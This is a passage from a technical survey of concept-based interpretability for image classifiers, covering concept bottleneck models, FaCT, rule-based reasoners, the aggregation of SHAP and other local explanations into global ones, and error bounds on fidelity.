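If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct that attribute's value, and the second part of the model recalculates the grade. Researchers call this an intervention. Suppose a model for recognizing trucks fails to detect a cargo bed, an attribute with a weight of 2.0. Raising the attribute's activation from 0 to 2.0 raises the truck score by 4.0. Interventions also provide explanations, such as "without the narrow joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis". They show how the model's prediction responds to a change in its attribute values, which may differ from how the disease would respond to a change in the knee.

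Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted attributes with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two attributes per x-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they had to correct several groups of attributes to see a large gain, partly because they chose the groups at random. The bird results are optimistic because they assume that experts never misjudge an attribute.

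A correction only helps if the attribute means the same thing in the second part of the model as it does to people. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 in the joint x-ray model, the predicted attributes drifted away from their labels, and replacing them with the true values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. Corrections also helped less when a linear read-out replaced the three-layer network, even though the two versions were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this difference, which is awkward because only the linear version provides a global table of weights.

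The benefit also depends on which attributes the user checks. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for bottleneck models, assumes that people can correct only a limited number of attributes and directs them to the ones most likely to change the prediction. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption from which a text classifier predicts the label. Adding one attribute to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on pictures from the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. However, the added attribute always came from the correct class. The test shows that the classifier responds sensibly to edits, but a user who doesn't already know the correct class might gain much less.

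### Bottlenecks without labelled attributes

Labelling over a hundred attributes in thousands of photographs is expensive, and Koh and colleagues list this as a drawback. Newer methods avoid this labelling, often by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. CLIP represents pictures and phrases in the same space, so it can score how well a phrase fits a picture.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, ask a language model for phrases that describe each class. They circle one point of a training picture at a time in red, and CLIP scores how well each phrase fits the circled area. The scores across points form a map for each phrase, and a new layer on top of an existing classifier learns to reproduce these maps. The final read-out gives each class only a few non-zero weights, which serve as the global explanation. The local explanation gives each attribute's contribution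 and a map of where it appears. Users can also edit part of a map, for example by reducing "tennis ball" near a dog's mouth, and see whether the label changes.

A language model that hasn't seen the pictures may suggest attributes that no picture could show, such as the taste of a food. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) therefore take the attributes from CLIP. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of pictures, and a multimodal language model describes the pictures in which each attribute is strongest. Another language model summarises the descriptions as phrases and removes any that describe something that can't be seen or only the background. Finally, an algorithm selects the phrases that together best reconstruct CLIP's representations.

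They then rewrite each picture's representation as a weighted sum of a few phrases plus a remainder, and discard the remainder before classification. This makes the model a bottleneck, because the classifier receives only what the phrases can express. Filtering out backgrounds is therefore meant to stop the model from using a shortcut, whereas leaving them out of a post-hoc explanation would hide one.

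These dictionaries can still be far larger than a task requires. Benou and Riklin Raviv use 4,741 attributes for ImageNet. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large sparse autoencoder and an ordinary classifier, called the teacher, and adds attributes to a bottleneck one at a time. Each round finds the pictures on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's, and the regions that the teacher uses but the bottleneck doesn't, then adds the attribute that best accounts for the difference. On ten easily distinguished classes, the eleventh round added a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

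The last stage of training repeatedly cuts off the list of attributes at a random point, so the read-out learns to work with any number of attributes from the top of the list. AnyBottle can then stop adding attributes once its confidence is high enough. It needed two attributes to pass 90% confidence for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear. On five of six image collections, it used 16 to 60 times fewer attributes than a linear classifier on the same dictionary. The exception was skin lesions, where it needed 135 attributes to reach 90% of its own best accuracy.

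AnyBottle selects attributes that make its predictions match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher's predictions have a sound basis. If the teacher relies on watermarks, the bottleneck is likely to include a watermark attribute. Stammer and colleagues argue that a person is more likely to notice such an attribute when checking a few dozen than when checking thousands.

### FaCT

In all these bottlenecks, a deep network still computes the attributes, and a user can't see how. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *FaCT* (Faithful Concept Traces) and try to make both steps exact, from pixels to attributes and from attributes to the label. Their method combines a special kind of layer with a sparse autoencoder.

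#### Layers that are linear for one input

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a curved or bent function. The constants don't belong to any input, so it is unclear how to divide them up in an explanation. FaCT uses B-cos layers, which have no constants. Each unit scales its list of weights, *w*, to length one and computes

output = (*w* · *x*) × |cos(*w*, *x*)|^(B−1)

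The cosine measures how closely the input *x* points in the same direction as *w*, and the number B sets how strongly the layer favours such alignment.

Suppose *w* is (1, 0), *x* is (3, 4) and B is 2. Then *w* · *x* is 3, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8. Multiplying the input by the weights (0.6, 0) also gives 1.8, so for this input the unit is equivalent to a linear one. The weights depend on the input. For (4, 3), the cosine is 0.8 and the equivalent weights are (0.8, 0).

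A stack of such layers is therefore also linear for any given input. Multiplying the layers' equivalent weights gives a single matrix that maps the pixels exactly to the class scores.

#### A dictionary inside the model

In FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues take a B-cos network trained to classify ImageNet pictures, freeze its parameters, and insert a sparse autoencoder between two of its layers. At each position in the picture, the autoencoder rewrites the layer's values using at most 8 to 64 attributes from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only this rewritten version, so activity missing from the dictionary never reaches the output. In the language-model graphs described earlier, such activity appeared as unexplained errors.

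The autoencoder has no constants either, so two sums hold exactly:

class score = sum of the contributions of all attributes

activation of an attribute = sum of the contributions of all pixels

In FaCT's explanation of one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" score. With dictionaries at two layers, the same arithmetic gives the contribution of one attribute to another. For example, a curve in the earlier layer contributes 2.9% of the activation of a wheel in the later one. These contributions are terms in the model's own calculation. Concept relevance propagation also produces maps that sum to the score, but it divides the score using a rule that was added after training.

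FaCT's equivalent weights, like SENN's, change from picture to picture, so it has no fixed table of weights for "truck". But all classes share one dictionary, so an analyst can compare an attribute's contributions across pictures and classes.

Adding the dictionary reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points across the architectures and layers tested. This figure compares the same B-cos network with and without a dictionary, so it excludes any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers in the first place. Classifying 50,000 pictures took 108 to 112 seconds with the dictionary and 104 without it.

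#### Deleting attributes

Contributions that add up exactly don't always predict how the output changes when something is removed. In the example above, the second input has an equivalent weight of zero and so contributes nothing. Yet removing it, which changes the input from (3, 4) to (3, 0), raises the output from 1.8 to 3.0 because the input now points in the same direction as the weights. A deletion test is therefore worthwhile even for a model like FaCT.

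Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran a deletion test on 400 ImageNet pictures from 50 classes. They deleted attributes from the most to the least important and recorded how quickly the top class score and the overall accuracy fell. A good ranking should make both fall steeply. Ranking by FaCT's contributions gave a steeper fall than ranking by gradients or by the Sobol indices that CRAFT uses, especially in earlier layers. The comparison puts Sobol indices at a disadvantage because they are hard to estimate for thousands of attributes. Even a coarse estimate, with an eighth of CRAFT's usual sampling, required more than 32,000 runs of the model per picture.

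In the early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because of a small set of attributes that were active in every picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these attributes represent the average of the layer's values, which the autoencoder needs to reconstruct anything. When they protected these attributes from deletion, the collapse disappeared, but FaCT's ranking still did best. An exact explanation can therefore give a large share of the score to attributes from which the user learns nothing about the picture.

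#### A basketball picture labelled "volleyball"

The shared dictionary is most useful for explaining mistakes. FaCT labelled one basketball picture "volleyball", and the ordinary heat maps for the two classes didn't show why. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues broke both scores down into attribute contributions. Four prominent attributes supported both classes: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. Another attribute supported only volleyball, and another only basketball, so most of the evidence the model found didn't distinguish the two sports.

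CRAFT, applied to the same picture, produced attributes that were easy to recognise. But it used a separate dictionary for each class, so what looked like the same floor appeared in both the basketball and volleyball lists, with nothing linking the two entries.

### One rule for an input and a rulebook for all

SENN and FaCT give exact local explanations but have no fixed global table, while a linear bottleneck has the table but is less flexible. The Unified Concept Reasoner, from 2024, is an attempt to combine the table and the flexibility in one model. Debot and Marra built it from two earlier designs that explain predictions with logical rules instead of sums, and they describe it in *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models*.

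The earlier local design, Deep Concept Reasoner, generates a new rule for each input and applies it to the predicted attributes. The choice of rule is too loosely constrained. If an object is yellow and not round, the rules "yellow", "not round" and "yellow and not round" all give the same answer, and the model may generate any of them. The earlier global design, Concept-based Memory Reasoner, learns a limited rulebook and selects one rule from it for each input. Suppose a car should stop whenever the light is red, and the attributes are "red light" and "cloudy". The model learns "red and cloudy" and "red and not cloudy" if the rulebook has room for two rules, but just "red" if it has room for only one.

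The Unified Concept Reasoner has two heads, or output stages. For each input, a network produces a list of numbers that decodes into a rule, in which each attribute must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. The local head applies this rule. The global head favours the stored rules whose lists of numbers are closest to the new rule's. During training, a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the new rule and the stored ones encourages the two heads to use similar rules.

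Debot and Marra tested the model on pairs of handwritten digits, with the possible digits as attributes and the 19 possible sums as labels. When the rulebook had room for 20 rules, the global head used four rules for a sum of 3: 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. On the training examples, the local head was 99.9% accurate and the global head 98.0%. With room for only two rules, the local head was just as accurate, but the global head's accuracy fell to 13.3%. An analyst can therefore take a large gap in accuracy between the heads as a warning that the rulebook is too small, without reading the rules.

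With 20 rules, the two heads used the same rule in 98.9% of cases where a sum was correct, but in only 74.2% of cases where it was incorrect. So the rulebook isn't a complete account of the local head. These are preliminary results on a simple task with a known set of correct rules, and they don't show that the heads would agree on photographs.

The rulebook also doesn't show how the model selects a rule. Suppose the only attribute is "sky" and the rulebook for "truck" contains the rules "sky" and "no sky". For a picture with sky, the first rule gives "truck" and the second gives "not a truck". The network that selects the rule has access to the whole picture, so it could decide the label by itself. Debot and Marra consider it an advantage that their model can match a black box with any set of attributes, but this is possible only because information other than the attributes affects the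 answer.

### The cost in accuracy

The traditional objection to bottlenecks is that they reduce accuracy. A model can't use evidence that its attributes leave out, and *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that accuracy may suffer when a task depends strongly on unknown attributes. Koh and colleagues recall that neural networks trained end to end, from input to answer, soon overtook early bottleneck models in accuracy.

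One reply is to choose better attributes. Across 11 image collections, Gong and colleagues' model averaged 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's full representation. AnyBottle came within two percentage points of its teacher on all six of its image collections, and beat it on one. These results largely answer the objection for common image tasks, but both studies compared their bottleneck with a simple classifier on the same frozen network. A network trained end to end for the task might do better than both. Specialist images are also harder, and Gong and colleagues' model lost 1.8 percentage points on skin tumours, which general-purpose language models may struggle to describe in the right terms.

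Another reply is to let some information bypass the attributes through a side channel from the input to the answer. This can restore accuracy, but Koh and colleagues point out that it can make interventions fail. If a user deletes "bone spur", the side channel may still carry evidence of it to the output. A side channel also removes the main argument for these models, because the explanation no longer covers everything that affects the decision.

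### The network that computes the attributes

A bottleneck can explain that the model classified a picture as a truck because it detected wheels, but not why it detected wheels. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used post-hoc methods to trace attributes back to the input and found that the attributes didn't correspond to anything meaningful in it. An attribute called "wing colour" might respond to something other than the wing. Attribute values may also carry hidden information about the label, a problem called leakage.

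Koh and colleagues respond by measuring how accurately the model predicts each attribute on new data. Their bird model got about 3% of attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear classifiers trained to detect the same attributes inside an ordinary network. They admit that this check can fail if the new data contain the same misleading patterns as the training data.

They therefore also trained the models on images with each bird species pasted onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. The bottleneck's error was still more than twice its error on the original photographs.

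FaCT addresses this more directly by letting a user trace any attribute to the pixels that produced it. If the "wheels" attribute responds to the road, a map of those pixels will show the road. But Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation may not be understandable, and volunteers found some of FaCT's attributes hard to interpret. Nobody yet knows whether a model without attributes like these could be as accurate.

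## Whether per-input explanations add up to a whole-model one

Models such as SENN and FaCT have no fixed weights for a class, so analysts have to build a global explanation from many local ones, usually by averaging. FLINT averages each attribute's relevance over a class, and Elisha and colleagues do much the same with their importance scores. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) averages activations over a random sample of each class's images.

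Some researchers define a global explanation as a combination of local ones. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, take the global relevance of a set of inputs to be the average of its local relevance. Critics reply that averaging can lose the most important information. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, conclude from an experiment on a language model that averaging destroys information about whether a feature pushes the output up or down.

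### Dilution and cancellation

Suppose 10% of a model's truck pictures show a snowplough, and the snowplough has a relevance of 1 in each of them, meaning no other attribute contributes more. Its average relevance over the class is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, FLINT's global explanation of "truck" leaves out the snowplough because averaging dilutes its relevance, even though it was a leading reason for the label in those pictures.

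Contributions with opposite signs cancel when averaged. If sky adds 0.4 to the truck score in half of the pictures and subtracts 0.4 in the other half, its average contribution is zero, the same as for an attribute that the model ignores.

Cancellation can't occur in FLINT's averages. Its activations are never negative and each class has fixed weights, so an attribute's nonzero contributions to a class all have the same sign. Dilution can still occur, because zeros count towards the average. In SENN, sky could have a coefficient of 0.4 in one picture and −0.4 in the next, so both cancellation and dilution can affect averages of its contributions. The same is true of FaCT.

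Averaging absolute values keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling out. Sky would then score 0.4, but the user wouldn't learn that it counts for the prediction in some pictures and against it in others. The share of positive contributions would show this, as long as the user also sees the sizes of the contributions, which TCAV's sign count discards.

Dilution is harder to fix because the 0.1 is correct, since snowploughs do play a small part in how the model handles trucks overall. An auditor looking for rare shortcuts needs the average over pictures that contain a snowplough (1) and the share of pictures that contain one (10%).

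#### When every local score is zero

Averages of absolute values can still be low for an input that matters. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows this for SHAP, a popular way to score a model's inputs. An input's SHAP value is the change in the model's output when the input's real value becomes known, averaged over all combinations of other inputs that might already be known. SHAP fills in the unknown inputs with values from other examples. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the inputs that score lowest.

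Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a two-input model whose data points all lie on a ring. The model's output depends on the first input, yet that input's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. SHAP mixes values from different examples, which creates combinations that lie off the ring, and the researchers chose the model's outputs for those combinations so that the SHAP values would be zero.

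They fix this by shuffling each column of the data table separately before calculating and averaging the SHAP values. The average then covers the unnatural combinations too, and they prove that an input with a small average has little effect on the output. The ring is an artificial case, and the paper doesn't establish how often ordinary models behave this way. But it shows that local scores can be uninformative even before they are averaged.

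### A test on GPT-2

SHAP can also cause cancellation in a model with fixed weights, because it measures contributions from an average instead of from zero. For a linear read-out, the SHAP value of an attribute is

weight × (activation − average activation)

If the attribute "wheels" has a weight of 1.5 and an average activation of 1.0, its SHAP value is +1.5 in a picture with an activation of 2.0 and −1.5 in a picture with no wheels. Over the whole collection, the signed values average zero, however large the weight.

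Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment compares local and global SHAP scores with what happens inside a language model. They used GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder that represents one of its layers with 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers on these features to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One was linear and the other a small neural network, and both were right about three-quarters of the time.

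A feature's local score was its SHAP value for one sentence, and its global score was the average of its signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the feature's real effect by setting it to zero inside GPT-2 and recording how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

They did this for 100 sentences, testing the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores in each. They then calculated the rank correlation between scores and effects, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. They compared only the sizes of the scores and effects when measuring importance, but included their signs when measuring direction.

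At first the local scores seemed far better on importance, with a lead of 0.682 for the linear classifier and 0.568 for the network. But most features with high global scores are inactive in any one sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing. Local scores could win just by reflecting which features were active. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore repeated the comparison using only features that were active in the sentence:

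| Classifier | Compared on | Local | Global | Local minus global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Importance | 0.202 | 0.285 | −0.083 |
| Linear | Direction | 0.144 | −0.311 | 0.455 |
| Network | Importance | 0.077 | 0.371 | −0.295 |
| Network | Direction | 0.094 | −0.438 | 0.532 |

On importance, the local scores no longer had a statistically significant advantage for the linear classifier, and they did worse for the network. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that averaging preserves information about which features matter consistently. On direction, the local scores kept a large lead, doing better in about nine out of ten sentences.

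That lead is due more to bad global scores than to good local ones. The local correlations with direction are barely above zero, while the global ones are clearly negative. For the linear classifier, the SHAP formula helps explain why. The global score is the feature's weight times the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 test sentences and in 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign mostly due to chance. The same global scores were used for all 100 sentences, so signs that happened to be wrong would have lowered the global correlation every time.

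In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each of 116 features in turn and measured the effect on GPT-2. The linear classifier's weights, which are also global, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.054 for the averaged SHAP values. A global explanation can therefore keep information about direction, but averaging signed SHAP values is a poor way to do it.

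Local and global scores also tied in a test with a known answer. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences, both achieved 0.792 at identifying the affected features, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. When they instead deleted a sentence's only emotional word, both were close to guessing.

These results come from one small model, one layer and one task. The SHAP values explain the added classifiers, while the measured effects are on GPT-2 itself, so that mismatch may account for some of the weak correlations.

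### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Some researchers look for sets of inputs that determine the output instead of using scores. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies two kinds. A local sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values in one example guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other inputs take. A local contrastive reason is a set of inputs that can change the output if they are altered while the rest stay fixed.

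Suppose a model takes three yes-or-no inputs (wheels, cargo bed and sky) and outputs "truck" exactly when there are wheels or a cargo bed. For a picture with wheels and no cargo bed, wheels are a sufficient reason, because the output stays "truck" whatever the other inputs are. They are also a contrastive reason, because removing them changes the output. If the picture has both wheels and a cargo bed, either is sufficient, but the output changes only if both are removed.

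A global sufficient reason must be sufficient for every possible example. Wheels alone are not enough, because when they are absent the answer depends on the cargo bed. Wheels and cargo bed together are a global sufficient reason. They are also the smallest global contrastive reason, since altering them can change the answer for any picture.

Under these strict definitions, an input that changes the answer for even one example in a million has to be in every global sufficient reason. For a realistic model, the explanation can then list nearly all the inputs, which makes it useless. Bassan and colleagues therefore also study a looser definition, in which a sufficient reason only has to preserve the output with at least a chosen probability. For global explanations, they average this probability over all examples.

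The table shows these probabilities for the truck model, assuming that wheels and cargo beds each appear in half of all pictures, independently of each other. The local column is for a picture with wheels but no cargo bed.

| Inputs held fixed | Local probability | Global probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Cargo bed | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Wheels | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

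In the local column, fixing the cargo bed lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.50, because having no cargo bed makes "truck" less likely. In the global column, fixing another input never lowers the probability. Bassan and colleagues prove that this property, called monotonicity, holds for every model.

#### Why the global problem is easier

Monotonicity makes a simple search reliable. The search starts with all the inputs and deletes one at a time, as long as the probability stays above the chosen threshold. It stops when deleting any remaining input would take the probability below the threshold. In the global case, deleting several at once would also take it below, so the result is subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it keeps the probability above the threshold. In the local case, deleting a second input might bring the probability back above the threshold, so the search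 can stop too early.

Surprisingly, this can make global reasons easier to find than local ones. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for neural networks and collections of decision trees, a subset-minimal global reason of either kind can be found in polynomial time if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a subset-minimal local reason is NP-hard even with a fixed dataset, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The same difference holds for sufficient reasons in a single decision tree when the inputs are independent.

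The gap in difficulty between finding global and local reasons is wider when the goal is to find the smallest one. If the inputs are independent and the dataset is fixed, a greedy search that keeps adding the most useful input finds a global reason whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For local reasons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant factor unless P = NP, even when the dataset contains a single example.

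Finding a global reason directly can be easier than finding a minimal local reason for each example and combining them. But a global reason contains less information. A user learns that wheels and cargo bed together determine the model's answer, but not which of them was present in a given picture or which label each one favours.

The looser version also brings dilution back, because it uses an average. Suppose a watermark changes the label for 1% of examples, and the other inputs fully determine the label for the rest. A set without the watermark still preserves the output with at least 98% probability. With a threshold of 95%, a minimal global reason can leave the watermark out.

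#### Inputs that matter only together

Koriche and Bounia criticise relying on a fixed dataset, which covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs when there are many. They also show that greedy search can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose the label depends on whether an even number of three particular inputs are present. Knowing one or two of them reveals nothing about the label, so a search that adds one input at a time has no basis for choosing any of them.

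They built a test around this problem, with a decoy input that is slightly useful by itself. When the search could choose three or more inputs, the greedy method usually picked the decoy and stopped. Their method, which uses Fourier analysis to measure the effects of combinations of inputs, found the right set in all 40 runs.

The difference was smaller on nine real datasets. Koriche and Bounia's method found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs and greedy search did so in 211, but the greedy sets were never more than 0.018 worse in probability. On the five datasets they report in most detail, their method took between 4 and 41 minutes to choose five inputs, while greedy search took less than a second.

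In the even-number example, changing any one of the three inputs always flips the label, so each input is a contrastive reason by itself. Counting these local reasons across data points would reveal all three inputs, which the greedy global search misses.

#### From inputs to attributes

These theorems are about a model's inputs, such as income or age, and applying them to attributes requires further assumptions. The attributes must completely determine the output, because otherwise something they leave out could change the label while they stay fixed. It must also be possible to change one attribute without changing the others, which is doubtful when the directions that represent them overlap in a hidden layer. Theorems that assume independence are a poor fit for attributes such as wheels and cargo beds, which tend to appear together.

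The second part of a concept bottleneck model, which takes the attributes as inputs, meets the first two requirements. The theorems then apply to that part, but not to the network that computes the attributes from the picture. With a post-hoc interpreter such as FLINT's, the theorems would describe the interpreter, and the predictor only as far as the two agree.

### Counting attribute sets across pictures

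In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues extend sufficient and contrastive reasons to attributes. They use CLIP to find a direction for each word in vocabularies of 150 to 300 words. They then erase attributes from the classifier's hidden-layer values and check whether the label changes. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of attributes that preserves the label when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label.

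For one picture of a ship, the attribute "harbour" was enough to preserve the label. To explain a group of pictures, such as all the correctly labelled ships, the method counts how many pictures share each sufficient set of attributes. It then lists the sets with their frequencies, so a reason that applies to 10% of the pictures is listed at 10% instead of getting a low average score. A user who reads only the top of the list could still miss that reason.

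A frequent set might only reflect the particular pictures in the sample. Canizales and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting each group of pictures into two halves and comparing the most frequent sets in each. The top sets, up to five per half, were stable in most cases. This test is stricter than comparing averages, because two sets that differ by a single attribute count as different.

They also looked for a few sets that together apply to as many pictures as possible. In each of the four groups they examined most closely, at least one way of erasing attributes produced five or fewer sets that covered every picture. Each picture can have hundreds of minimal sets, which makes this result less impressive. For correctly labelled cats, one algorithm found over 700 sufficient sets per picture on average, so it isn't surprising that some sets apply to many cats.

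Checking every combination of attributes would take too long, so the algorithms test each sufficient set only with all the other attributes absent. This also depends on the assumption that restoring some of those attributes wouldn't change the label. It is the same monotonicity assumption, which doesn't hold for local explanations in general. When Canizales and colleagues restored random attributes, the label stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the group of pictures, so some of their sufficient sets are only usually sufficient. They prove that the minimal contrastive sets don't need the assumption.

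Some frequent sets make little sense. For example, "fairy" and "coal" were each among the leading explanations for satellite pictures of farmland. The classifier may have a flaw, or the directions for those words may represent something else.

### Rules that cover a dataset

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) uses named parts of objects as attributes. For image datasets of birds and cars, people label the parts in 15% of the images. A program then transfers the labels to similar images by matching hidden-layer values. On a dataset with known labels, the program labeled 84% of the segments correctly.

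One method explains a picture by blurring most of it and looking for a minimal set of segments that, left unblurred, keeps the class score at 90% or more of its original value. A picture often has several such sets. Replacing the segments with the names of their parts turns each set into a rule, such as "head, wing and beak".

A greedy algorithm then builds the global explanation. It picks the rule that applies to the most pictures, sets those pictures aside, and repeats the process with the rest. Suppose "wheels" is sufficient for 90 of 100 truck pictures and "snowplough" for the other 10. The algorithm picks "wheels" and then "snowplough", so the snowplough appears in the explanation despite its low average relevance.

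But the algorithm has to find only one rule that covers each picture, so it can miss a shortcut that appears alongside a legitimate reason. If a horse's head and a watermark are each sufficient for the prediction in the same pictures, the rule "head" can cover them all, leaving the watermark out of the explanation. Counting every minimal set, as Canizales and colleagues do, would show both.

Rathore and Tadepalli build the rules from 70% of the pictures and measure how many of the other 30% the rules cover. This tests whether the rules apply to new pictures of the same class, but not whether they separate that class from others. The rule "head and wing" might cover every picture of a bee-eater and most pictures of other birds. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that the same rule may hold for several classes, so you can't use the rules to predict the model's label.

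They also tried rules about position, such as "head above body". These covered more pictures of birds and cars than rules that only list parts, but not more pictures from ImageNet. They left out rules about the background, which they considered uninformative, but this could hide cases where the model uses the background as a shortcut.

### Averaging within groups

Another option is to average local explanations within smaller groups. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) treats each local explanation as a ranking of the inputs and groups similar rankings, so that each group gets its own global explanation. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) uses channel relevances from concept relevance propagation to group predictions by the channels they relied on, and treats each group as one of the model's strategies. A user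 can then compare a new prediction with the typical member of the nearest group to see whether the model is doing something unusual.

If the truck pictures with snowploughs form their own group, the snowplough's average relevance in that group is 1. Because each channel's relevance is summed over all positions, this grouping avoids the problem that Hinns and Martens raise with grouping heat maps, where a moving watermark would end up in several groups. But the number of groups depends on the analyst's settings, and with too few, the pictures with snowploughs might be grouped with other truck pictures, which would dilute the snowplough's average relevance again.

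*GLARE* (2026) describes each class with either-or rules about combinations of objects. It also lets users choose a subset of pictures, such as those of one class that the model mistook for another, and ask questions about it in ordinary language. Answers include example pictures as evidence. Choosing a subset avoids dilution as long as the user thinks to ask about the right one.

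## Whether the explanation reports what the model computes

Local explanations can combine into a consistent global one and still describe an interpreter rather than the model they are meant to explain. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Parekh et al. accept an interpreter that nearly always gives the same label as the predictor, as FLINT's does for 91% to 99% of test images. Koh et al. and Parchami-Araghi et al. want the attributes to be part of the model's computation, so that a user can change one and see its effect on the decision.

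The main argument for approximating a model is practical, since people can keep the model they already have. But fidelity only measures how well the approximation's outputs match the model's, so an explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful to how the model reached those outputs.

### The same labels for different reasons

Suppose model A answers "truck" when a picture contains wheels, and model B answers "truck" when it contains a road.

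| Picture | Wheels | Road | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a road | Yes | Yes | Truck | Truck |
| Boat at sea | No | No | Not a truck | Not a truck |
| Horse in a field | No | No | Not a truck | Not a truck |
| Truck in a field | Yes | No | Truck | Not a truck |

If the test pictures include no trucks in fields, B has perfect fidelity to A. But B's explanation for each truck, that there is a road, is false of A. More varied test pictures would reveal this difference, but even agreement on every possible input wouldn't show how a model works. Two programs can produce the same sums, one by carrying digits and the other by looking up the answers in a table.

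### Bounds on the error

A separate interpreter computes its own output. Methods such as ICE and sparse autoencoders stay closer to the model because they rebuild its hidden-layer values from the attributes, and the model's later layers can then run on the rebuilt values. Kůr and colleagues describe these methods in one framework and prove how large the resulting errors can be.

They split the model *f* into two parts. The early layers, *h*, turn an input *x* into hidden-layer values, and the later layers, *g*, turn those values into the output, so *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)). An encoder *E* extracts attributes from the hidden-layer values, and a decoder *D* rebuilds the values from the attributes. Running the later layers on the rebuilt values gives a second model:

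*f*ₐ(*x*) = *g*(*D*(*E*(*h*(*x*))))

Kůr and colleagues measure every error as the square root of the mean squared difference over inputs. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original hidden-layer values and the rebuilt ones. The fidelity error is the difference between the outputs of *f* and *f*ₐ. The completeness error is the lowest error any function could achieve when predicting the model's output from the attributes alone.

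The completeness error can't exceed the fidelity error, because decoding the attributes and running *g* is one way to predict the output from them, and the best way is at least as good.

The link to the reconstruction error depends on how much the later layers can magnify a change. The Lipschitz constant *L* is a limit on that magnification:

‖*g*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)‖ ≤ *L* × ‖*z* − *z*′‖

If *z* is the original list of hidden-layer values and *z*′ the rebuilt one, the outputs differ by at most *L* times the difference between the lists. This holds for every input, so it also holds for the averages:

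completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error

With a reconstruction error of 0.1 and a constant of 3, the fidelity and completeness errors are at most 0.3.

An explanation also divides the score among the attributes. Adding the contributions to a baseline, the score when every attribute is zero, gives a total. The attribution error compares this total with the original model's score, and the additivity error compares it with the score from *f*ₐ. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third, so

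attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

If the additivity error is 0.05, the attribution error in the example is at most 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35.

The additivity error is zero when the decoder and the later layers together compute a weighted sum plus a constant. ICE meets this condition when it explains a class score through the final linear layer. The condition usually fails if the score is converted to a probability. It also fails if the truck score is the larger of two activations, wheels and cargo bed. Suppose both activations are 1, so the score is 1. Removing either attribute alone leaves the score at 1, so deletion gives contributions that add up to 0. Inserting either one alone raises the score from 0 to 1, so insertion gives contributions that add up to 2.

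#### How tight the bounds are

Kůr and colleagues checked the bounds on ResNet-50. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound, because the final layer barely responded to most of the reconstruction error. When they rebuilt an earlier grid of values, errors at different positions partly cancelled out, and the fidelity error was about a tenth of its bound. Training new functions to predict the output from the attributes reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the model's later layers were already close to the best available.

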